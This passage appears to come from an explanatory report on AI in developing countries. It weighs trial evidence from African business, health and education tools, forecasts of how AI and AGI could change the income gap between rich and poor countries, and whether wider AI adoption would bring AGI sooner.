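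Microsoft found that countries where such low-resource languages dominate, including Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after adjusting for GDP and internet access. This fits the argument, but the evidence is fairly weak because Microsoft's estimates are least reliable in poor countries, and countries like Malawi differ from others in more than language. Many educated Africans can write to a chatbot in English, French or Portuguese, so the obstacle is greatest for people with little schooling. Still, *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) describes the absence of African languages from large language models as a major concern for African policymakers.

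### Mobile money and leapfrogging

Optimists reply that poor countries can leapfrog, skipping an older technology for a newer one. Many Africans, for example, got a mobile phone without ever having a landline. Comin and Mestieri's estimates partly support this. The average adoption lag was 49 years for the telephone and 14 for the mobile phone, and the average intensity of use was 34% of the Western level for the telephone and 48% for the mobile phone.

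Fink and colleagues see leapfrogging in mobile networks, where they put developing countries' intensity at 98% of the advanced level for 3G and 135% for 4G. But these figures are based on how many people live within a network's coverage, not how many use it. No country can cover more than 100% of its people, so the 135% must partly reflect the model's adjustments. In the same study, developing countries' intensity for mobile phones themselves is only about 43% of the advanced level.

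Kenya's mobile money is the usual example of leapfrogging. It lets people store and send money with a basic phone, so many Kenyans could skip the bank branch, the payment card and the computer. But the sender and the recipient both needed access to a phone, a signal and some way to charge the battery. They also needed someone nearby who was willing to exchange cash for a phone balance and back. Mobile money therefore depended on a phone network already being in place.

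AI can use the same phones as mobile money, and it could let people manage without a scarce expert, much as mobile money let them manage without a scarce bank. The World Bank's small AI tools are built on this idea. But an AI tool has to process questions in the user's language, while a payment is a few digits that work the same way in every language. Mistakes are also harder to notice with AI. The recipient of a payment can see at once whether it has arrived, but a farmer may not discover that advice about a crop disease was wrong until the harvest fails. Even a correct diagnosis is of little use if the nearest pharmacy has no medicine, whereas money is useful as soon as it arrives.

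Mobile money also had an advantage in spreading, because each new user gave others one more person to pay and so more reason to join. A chatbot is about as useful to a farmer whether or not her neighbours use one, although neighbours who do may teach her how.

Leapfrogging can also leave people with a weaker version of what they skipped. Companies such as M-Kopa in Kenya sell solar panels on instalment to households that the grid doesn't reach. According to Global Voices, a small panel can run lamps and charge a phone but cannot continuously power routers, high-performance computers or local servers. A family with a small panel can use a chatbot, but a business that depends on AI all day still needs something closer to a grid connection. Leapfrogging is therefore more likely to shorten the adoption lag for AI than to close the gap in how intensively countries use it. In the past, the gap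 in use mattered more for income than the lag did.

### Differences within the region

Averages for sub-Saharan Africa hide large differences. South Africa, Ghana and Kenya have relatively high electrification rates, while over 80% of people in Niger, Chad and South Sudan live in areas without reliable power. AI use is also much higher in South Africa than in most of the region. Okolo and Raji cite research that lists Lagos and Johannesburg among the world's emerging AI hubs. Differences within a country can be just as large. A software company in Lagos may have a generator and a fast internet connection that a village school elsewhere in Nigeria lacks.

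By mid-2026, more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies, but Rwanda was the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries to have done so, according to the World Bank. A strategy doesn't prove progress, however, and Folli Herbert Amouzougan, a Togolese internet governance expert interviewed by Global Voices, thinks it is pointless to pursue AI before a working electricity grid covers at least 95% of a country. That threshold seems too strict, because people can already use helpful AI tools on a phone charged by a small solar panel. But his order of priorities makes more sense in Niger than in Kenya. A cheaper model that worked better in Swahili could help a shopkeeper in Nairobi almost immediately, whereas most people in Niger would need reliable power before a better model made much difference to them.

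## What does AI change in poor countries once it arrives?

Researchers have tested AI tools with business owners, health workers and students in Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana, and the results vary widely. Two tutoring programmes raised test scores. A clinical assistant improved health workers' notes without clearly improving their patients' health, and a business adviser hurt weak entrepreneurs while perhaps helping strong ones. Most of these studies were randomised trials, which assign the tool by lottery, so later differences between the groups probably come from the tool rather than from who chose to use it.

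### Why the same advice helped some businesses and hurt others

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from fast-food joints to poultry farms. The researchers gave about half the owners free use of a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the rest a standard business guide. They wrote instructions to fit the adviser's answers to Kenyan conditions. For example, it would suggest raising money from family, friends or a chama, an informal savings group, rather than from venture capitalists.

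Over the next two months, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profits on average, but results differed by how well a business had been doing before the trial. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser made weak businesses do nearly 10% worse, while strong ones may have done over 15% better. The evidence for harm is firmer. In the 2024 version, the estimate for strong businesses was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

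Strong and weak performers asked the adviser similar questions and received similar answers. The average owner got about two dozen suggestions and had to pick a few, and weak performers tended to pick generic ones. About 39% of weak performers without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. A discount that brings in few new customers lowers revenue. Strong performers more often chose changes that suited their own business, such as another source of power during blackouts or gaming accessories to rent out in a cybercafé. Otis and colleagues had planned to compare strong and weak performers, but they looked for this explanation only after seeing the results, so it is less certain than the finding that the two groups' results differed.

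In several trials elsewhere, AI instead helped weaker workers most. *Verified, not generated* (2026) points out that in those trials the AI either supplied expertise that weaker workers lacked or did a task it was reliably good at. For example, an assistant trained on the conversations of successful customer-support agents helped novices most. The Kenyan owners had to decide for themselves which advice to follow, and the weak performers were probably weak partly because they found such decisions hard.

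The participants were also better educated than many Kenyan traders. Their median age was 26, the median participant had a college degree, and Otis and colleagues recruited them through Facebook adverts. People with less schooling might find it even harder to tell good suggestions from bad ones, although this trial can't show that.

### Better notes, and perhaps slightly better care

Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship, provide most of Kenya's primary care. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult checks their work as they type up a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Officers must read a red alert before continuing, but they can ignore its advice.

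*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians, judging from the visit notes, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. The study's figures imply that, without the tool, about a third of visits involved a diagnostic error and over half a treatment error, so there was a lot of room for improvement. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. All but one of the paper's authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

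*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of almost the same tool, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. These raw rates are hard to compare because some clinics treated far more patients from one group than from the other (one had 329 with the tool and 24 without). After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The tool is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit but may have a small one.

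Failures were so rare that the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile effect. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospitalisation and death would take more than 100,000 patients. Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A missed defect like that might not have counted as a failure within 14 days.

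The officers also left much of the advice unused. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged about 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed only about 20% of the alerts, partly followed 57% and ignored the rest. The panel thought the officers' decisions were unjustified in 72% of cases. A more accurate model would not by itself get officers to follow more of the advice.

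Even a small benefit could justify the tool's price. The model cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group. These figures leave out the cost of the computers and electronic records the tool needs, which Penda already had but many public clinics lack.

It's also unclear how far better notes reflect better care, since a tool that flags gaps in the notes may improve the notes more than the treatment. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two Nigerian outpatient clinics, gives some reason to worry about this. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading a language model's feedback. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read some of the notes preferred the revised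 plans, but physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

Abaluck and colleagues also checked the plans against laboratory tests. The feedback led to fewer negative tests for malaria but more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and it did not significantly increase the number of cases found. One possible reason is that language models learn mostly from rich countries' medical data, which Agweyu and colleagues warn may leave them poorly calibrated to the diseases and resources of poorer countries. This would fit the results, because malaria is rare in rich countries and urine tests are easy to get there. But the test results alone cannot rule out other explanations, such as a model that errs on the side of ordering tests.

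### Tutors that raised test scores

Education researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

In Edo State, Nigeria, students in their first year of senior secondary school used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, in after-school English sessions for six weeks. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, found that their English improved by 0.23 standard deviations. The paper also reports a gain of 0.31 on a test that included questions about AI and digital skills, but students would naturally answer those better after six weeks with a chatbot. Students at every level improved, and girls and those who had started with better results improved most.

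De Simone and colleagues equate the gain to 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That is surprisingly large for six weeks of sessions, partly because students learn so little in an ordinary year. Teachers led the students through their exchanges with Copilot, according to Vota (2025), so the programme combined a chatbot with a teacher's time and extra practice. A student alone with Copilot might learn much less. World Bank researchers collected the data between May and July 2024, too short a period to show whether the gains lasted.

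Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, offers more than 500 short lessons. If a student struggles, Rori gives a hint and then a worked solution. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues tested it in 11 schools in Ghana (*Effective and Scalable Math Support*, 2024). Five schools used Rori for an hour a week, and the other six carried on as before. Between February and August 2023, students in the Rori schools improved by 5.1 questions on a 35-question test, against 2.1 for the others, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Rori could cost as little as $5 per student a year.

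The evidence for Rori is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The lottery assigned 11 schools, but the analysis treats the 477 students who took both tests as if each had been assigned separately. Students at the same school share teachers, so one unusually good teacher at a Rori school could account for part of the difference, and the result is less certain than the paper reports. About 30% of students in the Rori schools missed the final test, compared with 20% in the others, and those who missed it had started with lower scores. If those students would have improved least, the study overstates Rori's effect. The Rori students also did an extra hour of maths a week, which might have helped even if they had used a textbook instead. Rising Academies, which built Rori, runs the schools and employs one of the paper's authors.

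A tutor's design matters because students can use AI to avoid learning. *Verified, not generated* describes another trial, in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 could get answers without working through the problems, and their learning suffered. Rori's hints and the Nigerian teachers' supervision may have prevented the same problem.

### Does local adaptation decide the result?

The studies of the two clinical tools don't show whether adapting a tool to local conditions makes it work better, because neither compared an adapted tool with an unadapted one in the same clinics. Penda put its own protocols and Kenya's treatment guidelines into AI Consult's instructions, and its officers' notes improved, but its trial found no clear benefit to patients. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025), in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, tested the Nigerian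 tool "out of the box" because a tool that works without local changes is easier to spread, and it achieved little. The two studies also differed in country, staff and what they measured.

The history of AI Consult is better evidence. The first version gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then rebuilt it to run in the background. In testing, the new version raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, which officers could not have filled without drastically changing how they worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold. According to Korom and colleagues, the tool's effect grew after Penda began encouraging staff to use it. The share of visits that set off a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that officers were learning from the tool. Penda could make these changes without a better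 model, but it needed people who knew how its clinics worked.

But adapting a tool to a country is not always enough. The Kenyan business adviser had instructions about local conditions and still hurt the weaker business owners. It might have served them better by making fewer suggestions, or by helping them test one idea cheaply before committing to it.

Good instructions can't make up for missing data either. AI weather models learn from reconstructions of past weather, which combine measurements with the output of older forecasting models. Where weather stations are scarce, as they are in much of the Global South, the reconstruction relies more on the older model, including its errors. Training reduces the AI model's average error, which depends mostly on regions with plenty of data. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information and its Impact on Global Inequality* (Mozaffari, Duarte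 and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which a European AI model improved forecasts most in richer and more densely populated regions. A seven-day temperature forecast in rich countries was already more accurate than a one-day forecast in poor ones. Forecasts in poor countries could therefore improve while the gap with rich countries widens.

A forecast also has to reach someone who can act on it. Mozaffari and colleagues report almost no rigorous evidence that AI early-warning systems improve outcomes such as health, and point out that an accurate forecast does little to protect people without sturdy shelter. Farmers may benefit more, because they can delay sowing without building anything first.

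### What the trials leave open

According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Many of the rest presumably test how accurately a model reads scans or answers medical questions. Such tests are useful, but the Nigerian clinics show that reviewers can think highly of a model's advice while the doctors working there see little benefit.

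The trials also used models that are now old. The business adviser and Copilot ran on GPT-4, and AI Consult ran on GPT-4o. The Nigerian clinical tool also ran on GPT-4, according to Sautmann and colleagues. Newer models would probably give better advice, which should help more where the advice was poor than where people ignored good advice or chose badly from a long list. A more capable model can also be less useful if it is slower. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because feedback is of little use after the officer has made a decision.

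Small trials can't show what would happen if everyone had the same tool. Suppose a car wash in Nairobi follows an AI's advice and wins customers from its neighbours. The trial would record its extra profit, but the neighbours would lose about as much and would probably not be in the sample. If all the car washes got the same advice, much of the first one's advantage would disappear. When one person gets better medical care or schooling, the benefit comes less at other people's expense, so gains there are more likely to last as a tool spreads.

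None of the trials tested AGI, and they may be a poor guide to its effects. In each trial, a person had to choose a suggestion, respond to an alert or work through an exercise, and how well they did this explained much of the difference in results. An AI that could manage a shop's stock, prices and accounts by itself would depend much less on the owner's judgement. That might help the owners whom the AI adviser hurt in the Kenyan trial, but their work would also be worth less to anyone else who had such a system.

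## Would AGI widen the income gap between countries?

AGI would probably widen the income gap between countries, at least for a time, because rich countries have more of the machines and capital that it would make more productive. The gap here means average income in a rich country divided by average income in a poor one, which can rise even while both get richer. How much it widened would depend on how fast the leading economies grew and how many years the others took to follow. Published forecasts show only a modest effect, but they are for AI that helps with some tasks, whereas AGI would do nearly all intellectual work.

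### When machines replace workers

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, models a world with one rich and one poor country. Both produce goods with labour, robots and traditional capital, such as buildings and roads. "Robots" stands for new technologies in general, and the main assumption is that they replace workers, as the modellers explain in *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* (World Economic Forum, 2020). An AI revolution in the model is a rise in the robots' productivity, which affects the income gap through the share of robots in production, the movement of investment and the prices of traded goods.

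The rich country gains more because it already uses more robots. Suppose a robot costs $10,000 a year and does one worker's job. A firm will buy the robot if it pays its workers $40,000 a year, but not if it pays them $2,000. If robots account for 10% of production in the rich country and 1% in the poor one, a 20% improvement in robots raises output by about 2% in the rich country and 0.2% in the poor one. The rich country also has more of the traditional capital that robots need, such as warehouses for warehouse robots.

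Better robots also raise the return on investment in the countries that have the most robots. In this model, money therefore flows "uphill", from poor countries to rich ones. The usual textbook prediction is the opposite, because capital is scarce in poor countries and should earn more there. A Kenyan pension fund, for example, might buy bonds that finance an American data centre rather than lend to a cold store in Mombasa. With less investment, the poor country's GDP falls for a while.

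The effect on prices comes from an extended version of the model, in which robots replace only unskilled workers. Suppose a poor country sells shirts at $5 each and buys medicine at $50 a course, so ten shirts pay for one course. If robots elsewhere push the price of a shirt down to $4, a course takes 12.5 shirts. This worsens the country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to its imports. Alonso and colleagues find that worse terms of trade could permanently lower GDP in a country with many unskilled workers.

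Economists disagree about whether AI would draw investment away from poorer countries. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) find that a rising cost of capital slows growth in poorer countries at first, and that the resulting divergence is temporary but could last a long time. However, in *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) use a larger IMF model of the world economy and find that rich countries would, on balance, draw slightly less capital from the rest of the world. In this model, AI raises productivity in services that countries mainly sell at home, such as health care and education, by more in rich countries than in poor ones. Those services get cheaper in rich countries, rich countries' currencies weaken, and their exports rise by enough to outweigh the extra money they need for investment.

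The effect on prices depends on which workers the machines replace. Today's AI competes more with programmers and clerks than with tea pickers. If it makes software and professional services cheaper, a country that exports tea and imports software gets better terms of trade. Robots that could sew shirts would have the opposite effect on a country that exports shirts.

### Cheap labour as a disappearing advantage

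Many poor countries have grown by doing work for rich ones at lower wages. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reverse the gains that developing countries have made over the past half-century by joining the world economy. They argue that the new technologies tend to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, and to let a few winners take most of the market.

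To see why saving labour is a problem, suppose a British company pays $25 an hour for customer support at home and $6 in Nairobi. The $19 difference more than covers the added expense of working with people far away. If an AI does the same work for $2, Kenya's low wages no longer attract the company. The AI costs about the same wherever the company runs it, so the company has little reason to run it in Nairobi.

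The loss would follow an unusually good period for poorer countries, which have on average grown faster than richer ones since 2000, according to the Center for Global Development's blog post *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*. Export factories drew workers off farms in some countries, and call centres and software services employed many people in India and the Philippines. The post cites estimates that automation could remove up to 60% of jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030. Most African countries never had an export industry like Bangladesh's, so they would lose a route to growth more than existing jobs.

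Early evidence on whether AI is reducing outsourcing to developing countries is mixed. The World Bank reports that jobs outsourced to these countries through one large freelance platform fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. Freelance tasks are small and self-contained, which makes them easier to hand to an AI than a whole department's work. Some studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers abroad more productive, and others find no measurable effect.

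Technologies that save natural resources would hurt countries that export raw materials, although building AI systems also creates demand for some of these materials. Developing countries supply about half of the world's exports of the products that go into AI systems. But the five largest exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, so African economies have so far gained little from this trade to make up for the export income they might lose.

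An AI model is expensive to train and cheap to copy, so the company with the best one can serve customers everywhere, and a few companies can win most of the market. This also changes which governments can tax the income. If a British company replaces its Nairobi call centre with an AI service from San Francisco, Kenya loses the workers' wages, the income tax on them and the call centre's profits. It can't tax the new service, because neither the buyer nor the seller is in Kenya. If a Kenyan bank made the same switch, the Kenyan government could at least tax the purchase, though the AI company's profit would still go abroad. The Center for Global Development warns that unless governments find new ways to tax capital, they will lose significant revenue as labour's share of production falls. Korinek and Stiglitz want reforms to global economic governance that would share AI's benefits with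 developing countries. Without such reforms, the profits would stay with the AI companies' owners and the governments that tax those profits.

### What a delay costs

Suppose income per person is 100 in country A and 10 in country B. AGI raises A's growth to 10% a year for ten years. B gets the same benefit five years late, so it grows at 2% a year for five years and then at 10%. The ratio of their incomes rises from 10 to 14.6. If AGI raised growth to 30% instead, the ratio would reach 33.6.

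| Growth rate with the new technology | A's income after ten years | B's income after ten years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 134 | 12.8 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 259 | 17.8 | 14.6 |
| 30% | 1,379 | 41.0 | 33.6 |

The whole change happens in the first five years, because afterwards the two countries grow at the same rate. With g as the growth rate that the technology allows and D as the delay in years,

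final ratio = 10 × ((1 + g) ÷ 1.02)^D

Each year of delay therefore widens the ratio by about 1% when the frontier grows at 3%, by 8% when it grows at 10%, and by 27% when it grows at 30%. On recent trends, the Global South will take about three years to reach the Global North's current share of people using AI. A three-year delay would raise the ratio to 12.5 if the frontier grows at 10%, and to 20.7 if it grows at 30%.

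If AGI sped up growth, getting technology late could hold poor countries back much more than it has in the past. Comin and Mestieri found that using new technologies only lightly held poor countries back far more than getting them late. But a delay of a few years makes little difference when the leading country grows at 2% a year. If it grew at 30% a year, its income would more than double in three years.

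But living standards in B can rise even as the ratio rises. B is more than twice as rich at the end of the 30% case as at the end of the 10% case, even though it is further behind A. A person who cares mainly about poverty might prefer the 30% case. The ratio matters more for things that rich and poor countries compete to buy, such as scarce chips, and for how much power each country has.

The example also assumes that B never catches up. A late adopter could start with the newest AI rather than the version A had five years earlier, and might then grow faster than A. Even so, if the ratio reached 33.6 and B then grew at 8% a year while A grew at 3%, the ratio would take about 26 years to return to 10. B could also do worse than in the example if unreliable power or scarce capital kept its growth below A's after the technology arrived. The 30% growth rate is not a forecast either. Growth that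 fast would require factories, power stations and robots to multiply at a similar pace, and cheap AI alone might not be enough to build them.

### What the forecasts show

Most published forecasts cover AI well short of AGI. Cerutti and colleagues start with an assumed productivity gain in a benchmark country and adjust it for everyone else:

gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure, relative to the benchmark) × access

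Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could greatly affect. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 if a country can get the AI technology it needs and lower if it can't.

In services and other activities sold mostly at home, such as shops and hospitals, low-income countries score 0.47 on exposure and 0.35 on preparedness, while the United States scores 0.67 and 0.77. Multiplying the two scores gives low-income countries a productivity gain about a third as large as the American one. Low preparedness accounts for more of this gap than low exposure. Low-income countries would get about 70% of the American gain if they matched American preparedness, but only about 45% if they matched American exposure instead.

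Cerutti and colleagues fed these gains into their model of trade and investment. It produced the following increases in GDP after ten years, compared with a world without the AI gains:

| Region | Low productivity growth | High productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
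| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, including Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world | 0.7% | 2.2% |

South Africa is classed here as an emerging economy, Nigeria as a low-income country and Kenya as part of the rest of the world. The main finding is that growth gains in advanced economies could be more than twice those in low-income countries, though both gains are small. If the United States were ten times as rich as a low-income country, even the high case would raise that ratio only to about 10.3.

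Cerutti and colleagues also modeled restricted access to AI technology by halving the productivity gains of low-income and most emerging economies. The American GDP gain was then more than three times that of low-income countries. Raising preparedness to the level of the best-prepared country in each group narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In that scenario, the preparedness index for low-income countries rises from 0.38 to 0.48, which by the formula increases their productivity gain by about a quarter.

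These results depend heavily on the formula. Nobody has measured whether a country with half the preparedness gets half the benefit, so "more than twice" partly reflects how the researchers combined two indices. The model also leaves out foreign ownership of companies, so it doesn't count the profits that an American AI company would earn in Kenya. Those profits could make the gap wider than the table implies.

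The World Bank likewise expects AI's productivity benefits to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones if present trends continue. It attributes about two-thirds of the difference to wider adoption in advanced economies. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth (the rate an economy can sustain) from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones.

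Developing economies still grow faster than advanced ones in that scenario, so AI slows their catch-up without reversing it. After ten years at the World Bank's rates, a tenfold gap in total output would shrink to 7.5-fold without AI and 8.8-fold with it. The gap in income per person would shrink less, because poor countries' populations are growing faster. The developing-country average includes China and India, so it represents Niger poorly. A country that already grows more slowly than the advanced economies would fall behind faster if AI raised their growth more than its own.

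Forecasts vary widely. According to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* (2025), the World Trade Organization expects AI to raise global GDP by 12 to 13% by 2040, and to widen the gap between countries if governments don't act. Cerutti and colleagues estimate an increase of between 1.3% and nearly 4% over ten years. The direction of AI's effect on the gap is therefore more certain than its size.

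*The Next Great Divergence* (2026), from the United Nations Development Programme, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. Regions had almost the same incomes in 1800, but by 1900 the industrialised powers were far ahead. The article argues that AI could cause a similar split because the ability to use it is concentrated in some countries, while others are more vulnerable to disruption. In Asia and the Pacific, six economies together have more than 3,000 newly funded AI firms, while about a quarter of the region's people are offline. The comparison makes a large divergence plausible, but it can't show how likely one is, since chatbots have spread far more easily than steam engines did.

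### The case that poor countries have more to gain

Optimists start from the fact that AI threatens a smaller share of jobs in poor countries. According to the World Bank (2026), generative AI could automate 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. It could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2% of jobs in the first group and 18.7% in the second, a much smaller gap. Developing countries therefore have 3.6 jobs in which AI could raise productivity for each job it could automate, compared with 1.3 in rich countries.

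AI could also narrow the gap because expertise is worth most where it is scarce. An AI that reads X-rays saves a hospital some money in a city with plenty of doctors, but it provides a new service in a district with no radiologist. It takes a generation to train enough doctors, agronomists and accountants, so a country that could get much of their knowledge from a cheap tool might skip years of slow progress. The World Bank describes this as doing in a decade what might otherwise take a century. In the Indian state of Telangana, for example, an AI weather forecast helped some farmers save as much as $560 each.

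Small businesses could also benefit. Nearly 90% of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work in firms with fewer than ten people, and most of those firms have never been able to afford an accountant or a marketing department. About a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand already use AI chatbots in their operations, compared with a quarter in the United States. But that survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers, while more than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves. It therefore left out people such as street traders, who might gain most from free advice.

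The early evidence on jobs fits the optimists' case fairly well. After ChatGPT's launch, demand fell for workers in jobs that AI could automate, but by much less in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones. The World Bank blog post *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* also predicts that AI will affect jobs more gradually in the Global South. Low exposure to AI protects workers for now, but it also limits growth, because jobs that AI can't yet do get no more productive.

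The harm could also arrive before the benefits. According to eTrade for all, a joint World Bank and International Labour Organization study of 135 countries found that workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, even in poor countries. An employer in Lagos could replace an office clerk whose work is already digital before a nurse in a village clinic has the internet connection she needs to benefit from AI. Laid-off workers in poor countries are also less likely to have access to unemployment benefits or retraining.

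Estimates of how many jobs AI affects vary partly because researchers count different things. The figures of 4.5% for poor countries and 14.2% for rich ones cover only jobs that AI is more likely to automate than improve. Adding the jobs it is more likely to improve gives about 21% in developing countries and 33% in high-income ones. IMF estimates are higher, at up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. The IMF counts a job as highly exposed if its exposure score is above the median for all occupations, whether AI would replace the worker or help them. All three measures are higher for rich countries, but only the first is limited to jobs that might be lost, so comparing its 4.5% for poor countries with the second measure's 33% for rich ones would greatly exaggerate the difference.

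### What changes if machines can do all the work

AGI as defined here does intellectual work, and it might exist for a while before capable robots do. During that time, the work of lawyers and programmers in rich countries would lose value first. Manual work would become scarcer relative to intellectual work, and countries with many manual workers might get better prices for what they sell. This could be the best period for poor countries' terms of trade. But their call centres would still lose business, and rich countries would still collect most of the profits from AGI.

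The optimists' point about jobs would no longer hold once robots could do physical work as cheaply as people. Low exposure to AI protects a Kenyan farm worker only while machines can't pick tea. The forecasts by Cerutti and colleagues and the World Bank would also be out of date, because they are based mainly on the tasks AI can do now. The World Bank says the size of AI's effects will depend partly on its spread to manual tasks.

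Cerutti and colleagues didn't design their formula for AGI, but it gives a rough idea of what might follow. If machines could do every job, exposure would be the same everywhere, and low-income countries would get about 45% of the American productivity gain because they are less prepared. That is a larger share than before, but the gain itself would also be much larger. If American productivity doubled, theirs would rise by 45%, and a tenfold gap would become almost fourteenfold. With today's small gains, the gap barely changes under the same formula.

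Alonso and colleagues' argument holds up better under AGI, because they already assume that machines replace labour throughout the economy. Rich countries would start with more robots and more of the buildings and power lines that robots need. But the gap in robot use might not last. If the cost of the robot in the earlier example fell from $10,000 to $1,000 a year, the firm that pays its workers $2,000 would buy one too. Output in the poor country could then grow quickly, if someone financed the robots and the power to run them.

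Its workers might still not benefit. A firm that can rent a robot for $1,000 has little reason to pay a person $2,000 for the same work, so the robot's price would cap wages. Korinek and Stiglitz's warning about cheap labour would then apply to farms and building sites as well as call centres. A farmer would benefit from excellent medical advice for almost nothing, but she would also have to compete with farms worked by robots. She might still do well if she owned her land, because machines can't make more of it, but a labourer with no land and no share in the machines would have little left to sell.

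## Would spreading AI more evenly bring AGI sooner or later?

Spreading AI more evenly would probably change the date of AGI by a few months at most, and some ways of doing it would delay AGI. Frontier laboratories need researchers, money, chips, electricity and data. Poorer countries already supply some of these without using much AI themselves, and using more would increase the supply of most of them only slightly. Extra researchers could matter most, but training them takes decades.

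### How much faster would more researchers go?

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out the standard equation for the production of ideas. With a constant added for overall productivity, it is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of ideas. In AI it can stand for the efficiency of algorithms, so A doubles when researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute. dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, but λ is usually lower because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if people have already found the easy ones.

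If the frontier laboratories had 10% more researchers and λ were 0.4, progress would be 1.1^0.4 = 1.039 times as fast, a speedup of about 4%. A project that would have taken 60 months would take 57.8, just over two months less. The value of φ doesn't affect this result, because both teams work through the same ideas and the larger team does so faster.

The value of 0.4 comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program that its developers improved steadily between 2013 and 2024. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses this estimate because the data on Stockfish were by far the best available. It also allows for values between 0.25 and 1, which would save between six weeks and five and a half months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technology in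 general, which would save about four months. All of these numbers are shaky. Erdil and colleagues warn that in many fields no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

Even with λ at 0.4, two months is probably too high. The example assumes that the laboratories would otherwise have kept the same number of staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that laboratory staff has been doubling or tripling each year. At that rate, the laboratories add 10% every five to seven weeks anyway, so starting with 10% more people can't save more time than that. Also, according to Korinek's figures, algorithms account for only about 40% of the growth in effective compute, and more researchers would not directly speed up the rest. Allowing for both points, the saving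 is closer to two weeks than two months.

Another calculation gives a similar result. The estimates for OpenAI in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) imply that 10% more researchers would eventually make algorithms about 6% more efficient than they would otherwise be. At Korinek's rate of progress, algorithms improve that much in three or four weeks.

### Where the extra researchers would come from

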